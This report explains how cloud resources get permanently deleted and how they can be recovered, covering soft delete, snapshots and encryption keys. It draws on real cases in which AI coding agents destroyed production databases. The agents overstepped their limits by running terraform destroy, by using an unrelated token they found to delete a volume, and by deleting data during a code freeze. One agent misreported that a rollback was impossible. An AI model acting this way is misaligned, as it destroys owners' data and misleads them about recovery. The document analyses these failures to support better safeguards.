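# Permanent deletion of cloud resources: infrastructure-as-code, recovery windows and destroyed encryption keys

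## What it means to delete a cloud resource

Cloud computing means renting servers, storage, databases and networks from a company that runs them in its own data centres. NIST, the US standards institute, includes self-service in its definition, so customers can obtain and release resources "with minimal management effort or service provider interaction". A customer can therefore delete a database as quickly as create one, and nobody at the provider reviews the request first. Whether anyone can reverse the deletion depends on the service, on settings the customer may never have looked at, and on encryption keys.

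Until recently, deletion requests came from engineers or from scripts that engineers had written. AI agents, programs in which a language model picks and runs commands on its own, now send them too. In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online data courses, was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Fortune (2026) reported that the tool destroyed the network, services and database behind his live course platform. Two months later another agent deleted the production database (the one customers use) of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Both owners eventually got their data back, but neither could restore all of it without help from the provider's staff.

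### Resources, calls and credentials

A resource is any item that a customer can create and manage in a provider's cloud. Examples in Microsoft's cloud, Azure, include virtual machines, storage accounts, web apps, databases and virtual networks. Azure keeps most resources in resource groups, which are containers for related items, and deleting a group deletes everything in it. A group can hold up to 800 instances of most resource types, so one command may delete many resources.

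A customer deletes a resource by sending a request to the provider's API (application programming interface), the set of commands that a service accepts from other programs. The request can come from a button on a web page, a typed command, a script or an agent. Microsoft's *Use the Azure SDK for Go for control plane operations* says that every operation in the web portal, the command line or an infrastructure tool "ultimately calls these control plane APIs". The control plane is the part of a cloud that creates, changes and deletes resources. Salesforce's training module *Navigate the AWS Management Interfaces* says the same about Amazon Web Services (AWS). A box that asks "are you sure?" may therefore be part of the web page alone, in which case a program that calls the API directly bypasses it.

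A cloud provider's API checks whose credential a request uses (authentication) and whether that identity has permission for the action (authorisation). By default, it does not check who or what composed the request, or why. On AWS, the caller signs each request with an access key, which consists of an ID and a secret. AWS's *Secure access keys* warns customers that anyone who holds their keys has the same level of access as they do. A program can sometimes find a credential easily. Microsoft explains that when Azure's standard login code runs on a developer's own machine, it usually picks up the developer's existing command-line sign-in, so any program that uses that code there acts with the developer's permissions.

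The PocketOS deletion happened this way. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes an agent working in its staging environment, a test copy of its systems. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch, found a token (a string of text that serves as a credential) in an unrelated file, and sent a single request to delete a volume, or virtual disk, to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The whole process took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

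Railway does not dispute the mechanism. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API has always authenticated the caller and run the command, and that it handled this request as it would have handled one from a deployment script. But he and Crane disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover only one project or environment, and concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which kind to pick.

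A call to delete a resource needs only a valid credential with the right permission, unless the owner has added other requirements. AWS, for example, suggests letting a user start and stop machines freely but requiring a second login factor before the user can terminate one.

### Deleting through text files

Companies with many cloud resources usually manage them with infrastructure-as-code instead of creating each one by hand. Engineers describe the resources in text files, and a tool such as HashiCorp's Terraform creates them. For example, an engineer might write a file that lists a network and two virtual machines, and Terraform would create all three. If the engineer later removes one machine from the file, Terraform deletes the real machine the next time it runs.

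HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* divides the work into three stages. The engineer writes the files. Terraform then compares them with its state file, a record of the resources it manages, and produces a plan of what it will create, change or destroy. Once someone approves the plan, Terraform applies it. Terraform works through the same cloud APIs as everyone else, with whatever credential it has.

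In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes how he wanted Claude Code to remove some duplicate resources. The agent ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes the resources listed in the state file, but the state file it used listed the live course platform. That one command deleted the database, the network and the load balancers, although it didn't include any of their names.

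### What the provider keeps after the call

A cloud service can accept a delete command without destroying the resource immediately. Many services offer soft delete, which hides a resource but keeps it restorable for a set period. For example, a file deleted from Google's object storage no longer appears in listings and programs can no longer read it, but Google Cloud keeps it for seven days unless the owner has chosen a different period. Without soft delete, deleting a file normally cannot be undone, according to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*.

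The recovery window is the period in which a customer can still reverse a deletion. In *Postgres DB Recovery*, Railway gave shawn-gay (2026), a customer who had deleted the wrong volume, 48 hours to restore it. The customer learned from an automated reply that a restoration link was in the account's email.

Purging a soft-deleted resource removes it permanently before its recovery window ends. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview* gives the example of a stored password or key, which a user permanently removes by deleting it and then purging it. An owner can also turn on purge protection, which blocks purging until the recovery window ends. Microsoft states that nobody, including its own staff, can override this setting.

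Soft delete takes effect at the moment of deletion, but two other features, snapshots and versioning, make copies beforehand. A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database at one moment, usually stored by the same provider. AWS took a snapshot of Grigorev's database every night at 2 a.m. He lost the database at about 11 p.m., so restoring the latest snapshot would have left him without about 21 hours of changes. Some services narrow that gap by keeping a continuous log of changes. Railway, for example, says customers can restore its databases to any moment the log covers. Versioning is a storage setting that keeps earlier copies of an object when somebody overwrites or deletes it. Grigorev turned it on for his backup files after the incident so that previous versions would survive a deletion.

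A snapshot's safety depends on where it is stored. Grigorev had relied on nightly snapshots, but they disappeared from his console along with the database. Crane found in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and argued that a copy deleted along with the original can hardly be called a backup.

### Bytes and keys

A surviving copy is useful only if somebody can read it. Cloud services commonly encrypt the data they store, usually in two layers, which AWS calls envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the data, and a second key encrypts the data key. The service stores the encrypted data key beside the data, which is safe because the encrypted key is useless without the second key.

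To read the data, the service reverses these steps. It sends the locked data key to the provider's key service, as AWS's *Generate data keys* describes, gets back the unlocked version, and uses it to decrypt the data. If the second key is an ordinary symmetric key in AWS's key service, it cannot be downloaded, so the customer has no backup copy.

Anyone restoring a backup therefore needs both the stored bytes and the second key. If that key is gone, the bytes may remain intact on the provider's disks for months but be unreadable. For this reason, Microsoft recommends purge protection for encryption keys.

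### A test for recoverability

These pieces fit into one rule. It is this report's own formulation, not a provider's:

Data is recoverable at a given time if at least one copy has not yet been erased, any key needed to decrypt that copy has not yet been destroyed, and somebody has the right to restore it.

Here D_c is the time at which the copy is finally removed, and K_c is the time at which its key is finally removed. The copy becomes unusable at the earlier of these times, because reading it requires both its bytes and its key. An unencrypted copy has no key, so only D_c matters. If two separate keys can each unlock the same copy, K_c is the time at which the last of them is removed.

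Suppose someone deletes a database on day 0 and two copies remain. The provider keeps copy A for 35 days, but its encryption key is destroyed on day 7. The provider keeps copy B for only 10 days, but that copy's key is not destroyed.

| Day | Copy A | Copy B | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | bytes and key | bytes and key | yes, from either copy |
| 8 | bytes, no key | bytes and key | yes, from copy B |
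| 12 | bytes, no key | key, no bytes | no |

Copy A is kept for 35 days but can be recovered only until day 7, because its key is kept for only 7 days. Copy B can be recovered until day 10, so the data is recoverable until then, although a customer who read only the longest retention setting would expect 35 days. Keeping copy A for a year would not extend the recovery period, but keeping its key until day 35 would extend it by 25 days.

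The rule doesn't account for the age of a copy, so a copy can pass the test even if it lacks recent data that the business needs right away. PocketOS had a backup that its owner could restore immediately, but it was three months old, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

### Who is able to restore

The last clause of the rule, about the right to restore, matters more than it seems to. If only the provider's engineers can reach copy B, the customer's own recovery window closes on day 7, and recovery during the following three days depends on a support request.

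Customer-side recovery is what the customer can do alone, such as following the emailed link, restoring the hidden file or starting a new database from a snapshot. Provider-side recovery relies on copies that only the provider's staff can reach. Grigorev recounts that he got his data back this way. His console showed no snapshots, so he moved to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. AWS engineers then found a snapshot he could not see, escalated the case internally, and restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion. Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data too, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Crane still had no answer on whether it could. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whatever the customer's settings, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

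Other Railway customers fared worse. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong volume with the same API command and asked whether Railway had any copy. An employee replied that the command was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the dashboard. The employee did not mention disaster backups, and the exchange ends there, so it is unclear whether any existed for that volume or whether anyone looked for them.

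After the PocketOS recovery, docrocket-mad (2026), in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the same kind of recovery. A command inside the database had deleted the tables, but the volume that stored them was still in place. Someone replied that this was a valid user action, which the safeguards for deleted infrastructure didn't cover, and that Railway could do nothing without backups the customer had made or switched on. The customer was left trying to rebuild the data from the database's own log.

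Four cases, two of them from one company's forum, are too few to estimate a rate. I think they show that provider-side recovery can work when the customer has no options left, but that a customer cannot plan on it without a written commitment.

Since February 2026 the argument has been about who should guarantee that an agent's deletion can be reversed. Grigorev puts the duty on the owner. He calls the loss his own fault, no longer lets agents run Terraform commands and keeps backups outside Terraform's reach. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he puts limiting access ahead of trying to block each dangerous command. Abdelwahab puts more of the duty on the platform, and Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions through its API. Crane wants platforms to go further by requiring confirmations that an agent cannot complete alone and publishing commitments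 on recovery. The positions overlap, since Abdelwahab also wants narrower tokens and Grigorev needed AWS's hidden snapshot. Which position deserves more weight depends on how a tool comes to delete more than its user intended, how long each service actually keeps deleted resources, and whether the keys last as long as the copies. It also depends on whether agents recognise a command they cannot undo, and which safeguards still work when the agent has a valid credential.

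## The case for restricting agents and keeping separate backups

One side of the dispute holds that infrastructure owners are responsible for limiting what an agent can run and for keeping copies of their data that no routine deletion can reach. Grigorev came to this view after losing the production system of DataTalks.Club, his online teaching community, on 26 February 2026. He was experienced with Terraform, which he teaches in his own courses. He still uses coding agents but argues for limiting what they can reach.

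### The night of 26 February

The DataTalks.Club course platform ran on AWS and held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev was also moving the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. In his post as alexeyondata, he explains that he added the new site to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, which let the two share a private network and a bastion host, the guarded server administrators use to reach the others. Claude Code recommended keeping the projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

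Grigorev began deploying at about 10 p.m. He had recently changed laptops, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one, although he believed he kept it in online storage. Without that record, Terraform produced a plan to build everything from scratch. He told Rootly that the plan contained about a hundred new resources, when he expected five or six. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips requests for permission, so the agent was already applying the plan while he was trying to make sense of the number. He stopped it, but it had already created duplicates of some live resources.

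He asked the agent to identify the new resources and delete only those. In the interview he recalls explicitly telling it to leave production alone and to show him the list first. While it worked, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the state file, and copied the archive across. Thinking the cleanup had finished, he pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources.

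The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file, which was for the live course platform, replaced the new one. Grigorev did not notice. The agent then reported that it could not complete the deletions as it had been doing them and would run `terraform destroy` instead, because removing the resources through the tool that created them would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this logical and let it go ahead. When the site stopped loading, he opened the AWS console and found that the production system was gone.

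At first he was calm because he was counting on the nightly snapshots, but those were gone too. The event log listed that morning's backup, but clicking on the entry opened nothing. His support plan did not let him file a technical ticket, so he paid for an upgrade around midnight, and AWS replied in about 40 minutes. Its staff confirmed that the request had deleted the database and every snapshot, but they also found the hidden copy on their side. A phone call of up to an hour followed.

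While waiting, Grigorev rebuilt the network and servers with Terraform. AWS restored the snapshot the next evening, he created a new database from it, and the platform came back online. The table of course answers alone held 1,943,200 rows.

### Versions that differ from his account

Several retellings change who did what, or how much Grigorev lost. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, includes an AI-generated summary that states he "lost 2.5 years of data" but omits the restoration. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that both websites were wiped and that Grigorev uploaded the state file himself. He did supply the archive, but by his account the agent unpacked it without his noticing, and the losses he lists were all from the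 course platform.

The Terraform state was missing because of a switch to a new laptop, not a move to a new server, as Swiss IT Magazine's *Claude Code vernichtet produktive Daten aus zweieinhalb Jahren* reports. The difference matters because a single personal computer held the only record of what Terraform managed.

The most hostile version of events is that Grigorev ordered the destruction. Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder’s production database, Indian-origin peer slams ‘childish’ prompt* quotes a viral post by another founder, Varunram Ganesh, who wrote that Grigorev "tells Claude to destroy terraform" and then complains when it does. Financial Express' *‘Prompt like a 6-year-old’* likewise attributes the command to the way he instructed the agent, and adds that he restored the database with "AWS recovery tools". Grigorev's own post says that the agent proposed the command,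 he accepted it, and AWS staff found a copy he could not reach with his own tools. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* closely follows Grigorev's post on all these points.

### What Grigorev changed

He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and Claude Code may not write files in that work either. He generates a plan, reads it and runs the command himself. He writes that he had treated planning, applying and destroying as work he could delegate, and that this removed "the last safety layer". On 26 February he had approved clearing out duplicates without looking at a list of what would be deleted. A plan for the destroy command would have listed the live database.

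He also moved the state file to S3, AWS's object storage, so that Terraform reads the same record whichever computer he uses. If the state had been in S3 that evening, Terraform would have found the existing infrastructure and created no duplicates to clean up.

Most of the remaining work went into backups that Terraform does not manage. At about 3 a.m., an hour after the nightly AWS backup, a scheduled program builds a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program counts the rows in one table to check that the database is readable, then stops the database without deleting it, so that Grigorev pays only for storage. The previous day's restored copy is then deleted. In the Rootly interview, he describes another nightly job that exports the data to S3 as files independent of both the database and Terraform. A script turns those files back into a working database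 on his own machine. He uses that database for experiments, so he would probably notice quite soon if the exports stopped working.

The daily check counts the rows in one table, which shows that the database opens and the table isn't empty, but not that yesterday's homework is there. The copies are made from the nightly backup, so a second late-evening deletion could still erase most of a day's submissions. But he can now recover faster, because he can start the stopped copy himself instead of waiting a day for AWS.

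Even a modest check of backups is worthwhile, because an owner may not discover that one has failed until it is needed. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 had to postpone a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, from November to 2027 after the finished edit vanished from a server. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, a Swedish newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent that the production company had given access. TV4 blamed human factors and a failed backup system, without ruling AI out. The raw footage survived, so the crew can cut the season again, but a working backup of the edit would have made that unnecessary, whatever the cause of the deletion.

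Grigorev also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. This setting blocks deletion of a resource until someone turns the protection off, though he concedes that a typed command can do that. AI Shipping Labs now has its own Terraform project but shares an AWS account with the course platform. A mistaken `terraform destroy` therefore cannot delete his new copies, but an agent with a powerful credential for the whole account perhaps could.

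### Why the duty should fall on the owner

The best argument for this view is that only the owner knows which data matters. On the evening of the deletion, Grigorev wanted to delete duplicates of resources he needed to keep. AWS could not tell from the delete request that it covered the wrong set.

The owner also knows how bad each loss would be. While he waited for AWS, Grigorev was working out how to recover the data engineering course then in progress, whose students had reached the final modules. He writes that the loss would have been permanent for the older courses. Grigorev, unlike AWS, could have ranked his data this way at any time before the deletion and prioritized his backups accordingly.

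A provider cannot solve this by keeping everything, because some customers delete data so that it no longer exists. A commenter who says he worked at AWS for many years makes this point in *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), a discussion of Grigorev's post on the programmers' forum Hacker News. He calls the disappearance of deleted data a security promise to the customer. If he is right, somebody has to separate the data that must survive from the data that must go, and do it before the delete command runs.

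AWS's customer agreement is another reason to restrict agents and keep separate backups. It makes customers responsible for backing up their content and for all activity in their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS's own breach caused it. Agunbiade (2026), in *Thinking of using AI with Terraform?*, applies the same principle to agents, arguing that AI has changed how engineers write infrastructure code but that they still answer for production failures. Amazon has applied it to its own staff, calling an AWS outage in December "user error". The outage followed changes that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make, according to a Financial Times report cited by Nolan (2026) in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*.

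These statements are less persuasive than the argument about knowledge. A contract determines who bears a loss, not who could most easily have prevented it, and Amazon sells the tool it said was not to blame.

The argument about knowledge is right that the owner must choose what to protect, but an owner can choose correctly and still misunderstand how the service treats the backups. Grigorev knew exactly which database he had to keep. He didn't know that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its automated backups. AWS knew this, whereas Grigorev told Rootly it was "completely new information to me".

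### The trouble with asking this of small teams

People who work alone or in small teams often adopt agents to avoid this kind of work. Grigorev ran the platform by himself and kept its development and production versions in a single Terraform state because he saw no point in separating them. He says that if each service had its own team, he would use separate AWS accounts so that an agent working in development could not touch production. He considers it "overkill" for someone working alone to submit a change to an approval system and then approve it.

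He is not unusual in this. Agunbiade goes through what was missing from the setup:

- a shared state file
- credentials with limited rights
- a review between the plan and its execution
- protection on the database

Many Terraform setups begin without these safeguards because that suits small teams, Agunbiade writes. Agunbiade recommends an automated pipeline in which colleagues review every plan before anything runs. Agunbiade's employer, Gruntwork, sells such a pipeline, and a one-person company has no colleagues to review its plans.

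The more awkward part of the objection is that Grigorev was supervising the agent throughout. He overruled its advice, chose the mode that skips permission requests, handed over the archive and watched the destroy command start. The only thing he didn't know was that the state file had changed. Asking him to approve the command would have added little, since he had already seen it and agreed with it.

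Programmers disagree about how closely anyone can keep checking an agent's work. In the discussion that dsr12 started, one commenter refuses to believe anybody who claims to check an agent's every step as carefully as their own work. Another replies that he does, by giving specific instructions, working in small pieces and reviewing each piece before going on, and says he would never let an agent run `terraform destroy`. An Amazon engineer quoted by Nolan supports the first view, saying that colleagues have become so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". These are anecdotes, but a safeguard that works only for the most careful engineers will not protect the less careful ones, who need it most.

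Grigorev's nightly export is a more reliable safeguard than his rule that he must read every plan. The rule depends on his paying attention, which he failed to do at 11 p.m. that Thursday, although he now has a list to read where before he had only the agent's description. The export runs whether or not he is paying attention, and it takes little work once it is set up. He seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. He told Rootly that an agent should have no access to a production database, but that he accepts the trade-off in his own case because he has backups he trusts. He added that the remaining problem is overconfidence in his Terraform skills.

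### The copy he could not see

Grigorev set up the exports, the daily restored copy and the remote state file only after the deletion, so the incident shows why he needed them but not whether they work.

It also doesn't show that another AWS customer could expect the same rescue. According to *DeleteDBInstance*, AWS's reference page for the command, automated backups are deleted with the database and "can't be recovered", while manual snapshots remain. But in *Deleting a DB instance*, AWS advises anyone who accidentally deletes a database to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". AWS doesn't promise that recovery will be possible. The two pages are compatible if the first describes what customers can do themselves and the second what AWS staff can sometimes do for them.

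The former AWS employee in the thread that dsr12 started calls Grigorev extremely lucky and says that, in his experience, staff could almost never recover deleted customer data. He guesses that support had just found a final snapshot, which the database service takes by default when a customer deletes a database. That fits poorly with Grigorev's account, because a final snapshot would normally appear in the customer's list, and this one appeared only after AWS had spent a day restoring it.

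It is also unclear whether everything came back. Grigorev gives no row count from before the deletion to compare with the 1,943,200, and he does not say when AWS made the snapshot. If it was the nightly backup, it lacked most of that day's submissions. The case establishes only that the copy that rescued the platform was one AWS had kept without his asking for it or knowing it existed, which supports the other side of the dispute as much as his own.

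## The case for making every deletion undoable, and its limits

Some engineers think every cloud platform should keep copies like the one that saved Grigorev's database, and let customers reverse a deletion themselves. Abdelwahab made that case in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, before PocketOS lost its database. He wrote that when someone wipes out production with a bad Terraform or Kubernetes file, the tools are at fault, not the person's skill. Railway therefore gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a project or a volume. But this applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, and on 24 April 2026 an agent deleted PocketOS's production volume through the API.

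### The weekend at PocketOS

Crane stresses that he was paying for Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, to run the agent and had written safety rules into the project's configuration. The agent's request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so nothing in the command showed that it targeted production.

Crane wrote to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on the social network X within ten minutes of the deletion. Cooper answered that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". But Railway's documentation page *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the call would permanently delete the volume and all its data, and an employee had already quoted that warning to antjanlaban.

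On Saturday morning people came to collect their rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. The three-month-old backup got the software running again, but the reservations and customer accounts created since then were missing. Stripe, the payment processor, kept billing the newest customers, even though their accounts no longer existed in the restored database. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to sort out.

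The data then came back, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware reproduces a post of 27 April in which Crane wrote that Cooper had just messaged him to say Railway had recovered it.

Some reports from before the data was recovered are now misleading. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says the deletion wiped out months of data and caused a 30-hour outage. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, also reports a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". But the months of data were recovered, and the 30 hours in Crane's post are how long he had waited for an answer from Railway. By then his customers were already working from the old backup. The AI Incident Database does record that Railway helped recover the data.

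### What happened to the backups

The two first-hand accounts differ most on the backups. Crane writes that Railway stores a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deletes them too. Abdelwahab says the backups only looked unavailable and attributes this to a cascading delete, which removes a record and every record that depends on it.

The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, doubts that Railway literally keeps backups inside the volume, but Crane may be closer to the truth than that doubt suggests. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes volume backups as incremental, copy-on-write snapshots. Such a snapshot shares unchanged blocks of data with the original and stores only the differences, so it normally sits on the same storage. Abdelwahab's earlier article also shows that Railway finishes deleting a volume by running a recursive destroy command.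 In ZFS, the file system Railway uses, that command also removes the volume's snapshots.

If the 24 April call ran that step, the ordinary backups were gone, and the data must have come from Railway's offsite "disaster backups". Abdelwahab implies this but doesn't say outright which copy his colleagues restored.

Crane was in any case right about what he could reach, and he had no way of knowing what else existed. On 14 April, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), in *Volume accidentally overwritten*, asked for help with a volume that had held three months of production data. Railway's support bot replied that the company had no infrastructure-level snapshots beyond the backups that customers configure. In May, after Abdelwahab had publicly described the disaster backups, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked for the same help and was not offered a disaster backup.

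The bot may have been wrong. Or Railway may keep these copies to recover from its own disasters, not from customers' mistakes. That would fit the purposes Abdelwahab lists, which are hardware failure, natural disaster and the loss of a data centre. PocketOS would then be an exception, and an unusually public one, since Crane's post had become what Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* calls a viral warning. We can only guess whether the publicity made any difference.

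PocketOS was also partly responsible for the failure. The Daily WTF infers from the three-month-old backup that the company had once made copies outside Railway's volume system and then stopped. It also criticises PocketOS for leaving a token where an agent could find it.

### The agent's confession

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action and published the reply as an on-the-record confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed a staging deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given.

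The model's reply is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model answers any question by predicting a plausible continuation of the text it has been given. The Daily WTF points out that this text already included the safety rules. Crane's question also followed a deletion that had plainly gone wrong, so a list of broken rules was a likely reply whatever the cause. The site adds that, with the right prompt, the model would confess to a crime it could not have committed.

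The rule that the agent quoted against itself supports this reading. It forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the agent applied the rule to something it doesn't cover. Both companies say that the agent found the token and then sent the request. Nobody has established why it chose deletion to fix a credential problem, and Abdelwahab's statement that the agent "decided" it was a reasonable step is also unproven.

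An agent's statements about recovery deserve the same caution. An agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted the production database of an investor, Jason Lemkin, during a code freeze and then told him that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. A Russian report by Antipov (July 2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes Claude Opus 5 mistaking a live environment for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. An owner whose agent reports that data is gone has to check for copies, because the message doesn't show whether any exist.

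### One deletion, two sets of rules

Railway's dashboard and API handled the same deletion very differently. In the dashboard, the user first staged and reviewed the change. Railway's server then checked that the user could access the environment. For a destructive change, it also required an administrator and, if the account had one set up, a second login factor.

After those checks, the server wrote a future deletion time into the volume's record, emailed the administrators and waited 48 hours. If someone cancelled, the server cleared the deletion time and restored the volume. It also cleared the deletion time if the waiting process failed, so an error left the data in place. A second process destroyed the volume only after 48 hours without a cancellation.

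Abdelwahab's earlier article includes the code for this. The code deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay, or if the request lacks a user or the identifier of a staged change. A direct API call doesn't go through a staged change, which probably explains why the agent's request got no delay.

One reason to leave immediate deletion in the API was that engineers' scripts create and delete resources all day and rely on each deletion taking effect when requested. In *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, a discussion of Crane's post, a commenter called tee-es-gee writes from a service provider's point of view that immediate deletion may have been acceptable until now. People rarely deleted a whole volume through an API, and those who did probably understood the consequences. The commenter argues that agents are resourceful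 at finding a call that lets them start from a clean slate.

Within days, Railway changed its API so that volume deletions soft-delete for 48 hours. *Changelog #0288* announced the change and opened with the remark that "one curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". Curl is a common program for sending web requests, and the agent had used it. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway employee confirmed that the company had changed the command PocketOS's agent called. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now also delays deleting the backups.

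This is good evidence for making deletions undoable. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes. If Railway had made the change a week earlier, he could probably have cancelled the deletion that afternoon, even if the agent and token had been the same. The safeguard would not have depended on the agent following its rules, or on Crane knowing what his token could do.

### Asking a program whether it is sure

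Crane's own list of demands is about other things. He wants five changes before any company markets a connection between agents and an API that can destroy data:

- a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as an approval by text message or email
- tokens that customers can limit by operation, environment and resource
- backups stored somewhere other than the volume they protect
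- published commitments on recovery
- enforcement in the API and the token system, because a model can ignore written instructions

None of the five is a grace period, although he does complain that Railway's API had no cooldown for destructive operations.

The first demand drew the most scepticism. When a program calls an API, there may be nobody at the keyboard to answer "are you sure?". An agent can answer "yes" itself, or type the volume's name if the service requires it. Splitting the deletion into two calls doesn't help much either, since an agent that has found one call can find the next. The Daily WTF notes that most cloud providers offer no such confirmation step, and argues that a caller with the proper credentials has already shown enough intent.

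A two-call design might stop some mistaken deletions, though not reliably, if the reply to the first call listed what the deletion would remove. An agent that had mistaken production for staging would then get a reply containing the word "production" before making the second call.

The objection is less convincing against approval by text message, which is mostly what Crane asks for, because an agent cannot give that approval unless it can also read the owner's messages. But requiring approval would burden everyone else. A team whose scripts delete fifty test databases a night would need somebody to approve fifty messages, and that person would soon stop reading them. With a grace period, people only have to act after a mistake, when they have a reason to pay attention.

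Narrower tokens might not have protected PocketOS either. The Daily WTF examined Railway's token creation and found that even the narrowest kind allows any action within one environment. A token created for changing production web domains could still have been used to delete the production volume.

### What the 48 hours leave out

Abdelwahab writes that Railway's philosophy has always been that "every action is undo-able". Customers' questions since April show that some actions can't be undone.

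| Action on Railway | Can the customer reverse it? |
|---|---|
| deleting a volume in the dashboard | yes, for 48 hours |
| deleting a volume through the API | yes, for 48 hours, since late April 2026 |
| wiping a volume's contents | only from a copy kept elsewhere |
| emptying the tables in a database | only from backups set up beforehand |

The third row comes from muckenhammer-create, who had replaced a production volume and was told that a deleted volume has a 48-hour recovery window, but that for a wiped one there was "unfortunately no path forward". The fourth row is the limit that docrocket-mad ran into, and the customer in *Volume data loss* got a similar answer after finding a live application's tables empty. All four actions can mean the same loss for the owner, and an agent trying to clear a database could choose any of them.

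The undo also has to reach someone who can use it. The restoration link goes to the workspace's administrators, and the volume stays frozen until one of them follows it. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer tried to recover the data by reconnecting the volume to a service, which doesn't work during the 48 hours.

meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, had the opposite trouble. The API reported success, but the volume still appeared in the list, so meirelon assumed that the deletion had failed and tried four more times. The success message didn't mention the 48 hours. Nor did the volume appear in the dashboard, because Railway draws each volume on the card of the service that uses it and this one had no service. For such a volume the email was the only way to discover that a deletion was pending and could still be cancelled. Meirelon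 suggested that the message should read "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", which would also tell an agent, or the person reading its log, that there was still time.

### Deletions that have to be final

Even a perfect undo would have to expire, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have companies erase their personal data without undue delay. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, a company must respond within one month of receiving a request, and can take two more months for complex requests if it explains why.

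Regulators have started to check how organisations handle erasure requests. In 2025, 32 European authorities examined 764 organisations, according to a law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, published the findings in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). The recurring problems it lists include organisations without proper internal procedures and organisations that anonymise data badly instead of deleting it. Soft delete could lead a company into a similar mistake, since the record vanishes from the screen while the company still holds it.

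Backups make erasure harder, because removing one person's records from an old backup means rewriting it, which is slow and may damage it. Regulators allow for this to some extent. The British regulator, for example, accepts in its guidance that data can remain in a backup until the normal schedule overwrites it, provided the company doesn't use it in the meantime and is open about the delay. A 48-hour recovery window fits easily into such a schedule, but a longer one takes more planning. If a company deletes a record 20 days after the request and its storage keeps deleted data for another 30, the company still holds the record on day 50.

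Restoring a backup can also reverse an erasure. If PocketOS had erased a customer's details on request in March, restoring the January backup would have brought them back. A company that restores old copies therefore needs a list of the erasures made since the backup, so that it can repeat them.

Security is a second reason to make some deletions final. If a developer uploads a file containing a password to cloud storage by mistake and then deletes it, soft delete or versioning lets anyone with the right to restore the file still read the password. For passwords and tokens, the better remedy is to revoke them, which makes every copy useless. PocketOS could do this with the token its agent had found. But nobody can revoke a medical diagnosis or a passport scan, so if one ends up in the wrong place, the owner may want it gone at once, and a grace period prolongs the exposure. An intruder who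 had taken over an administrator's mailbox could also use the restoration link to recover the deleted data.

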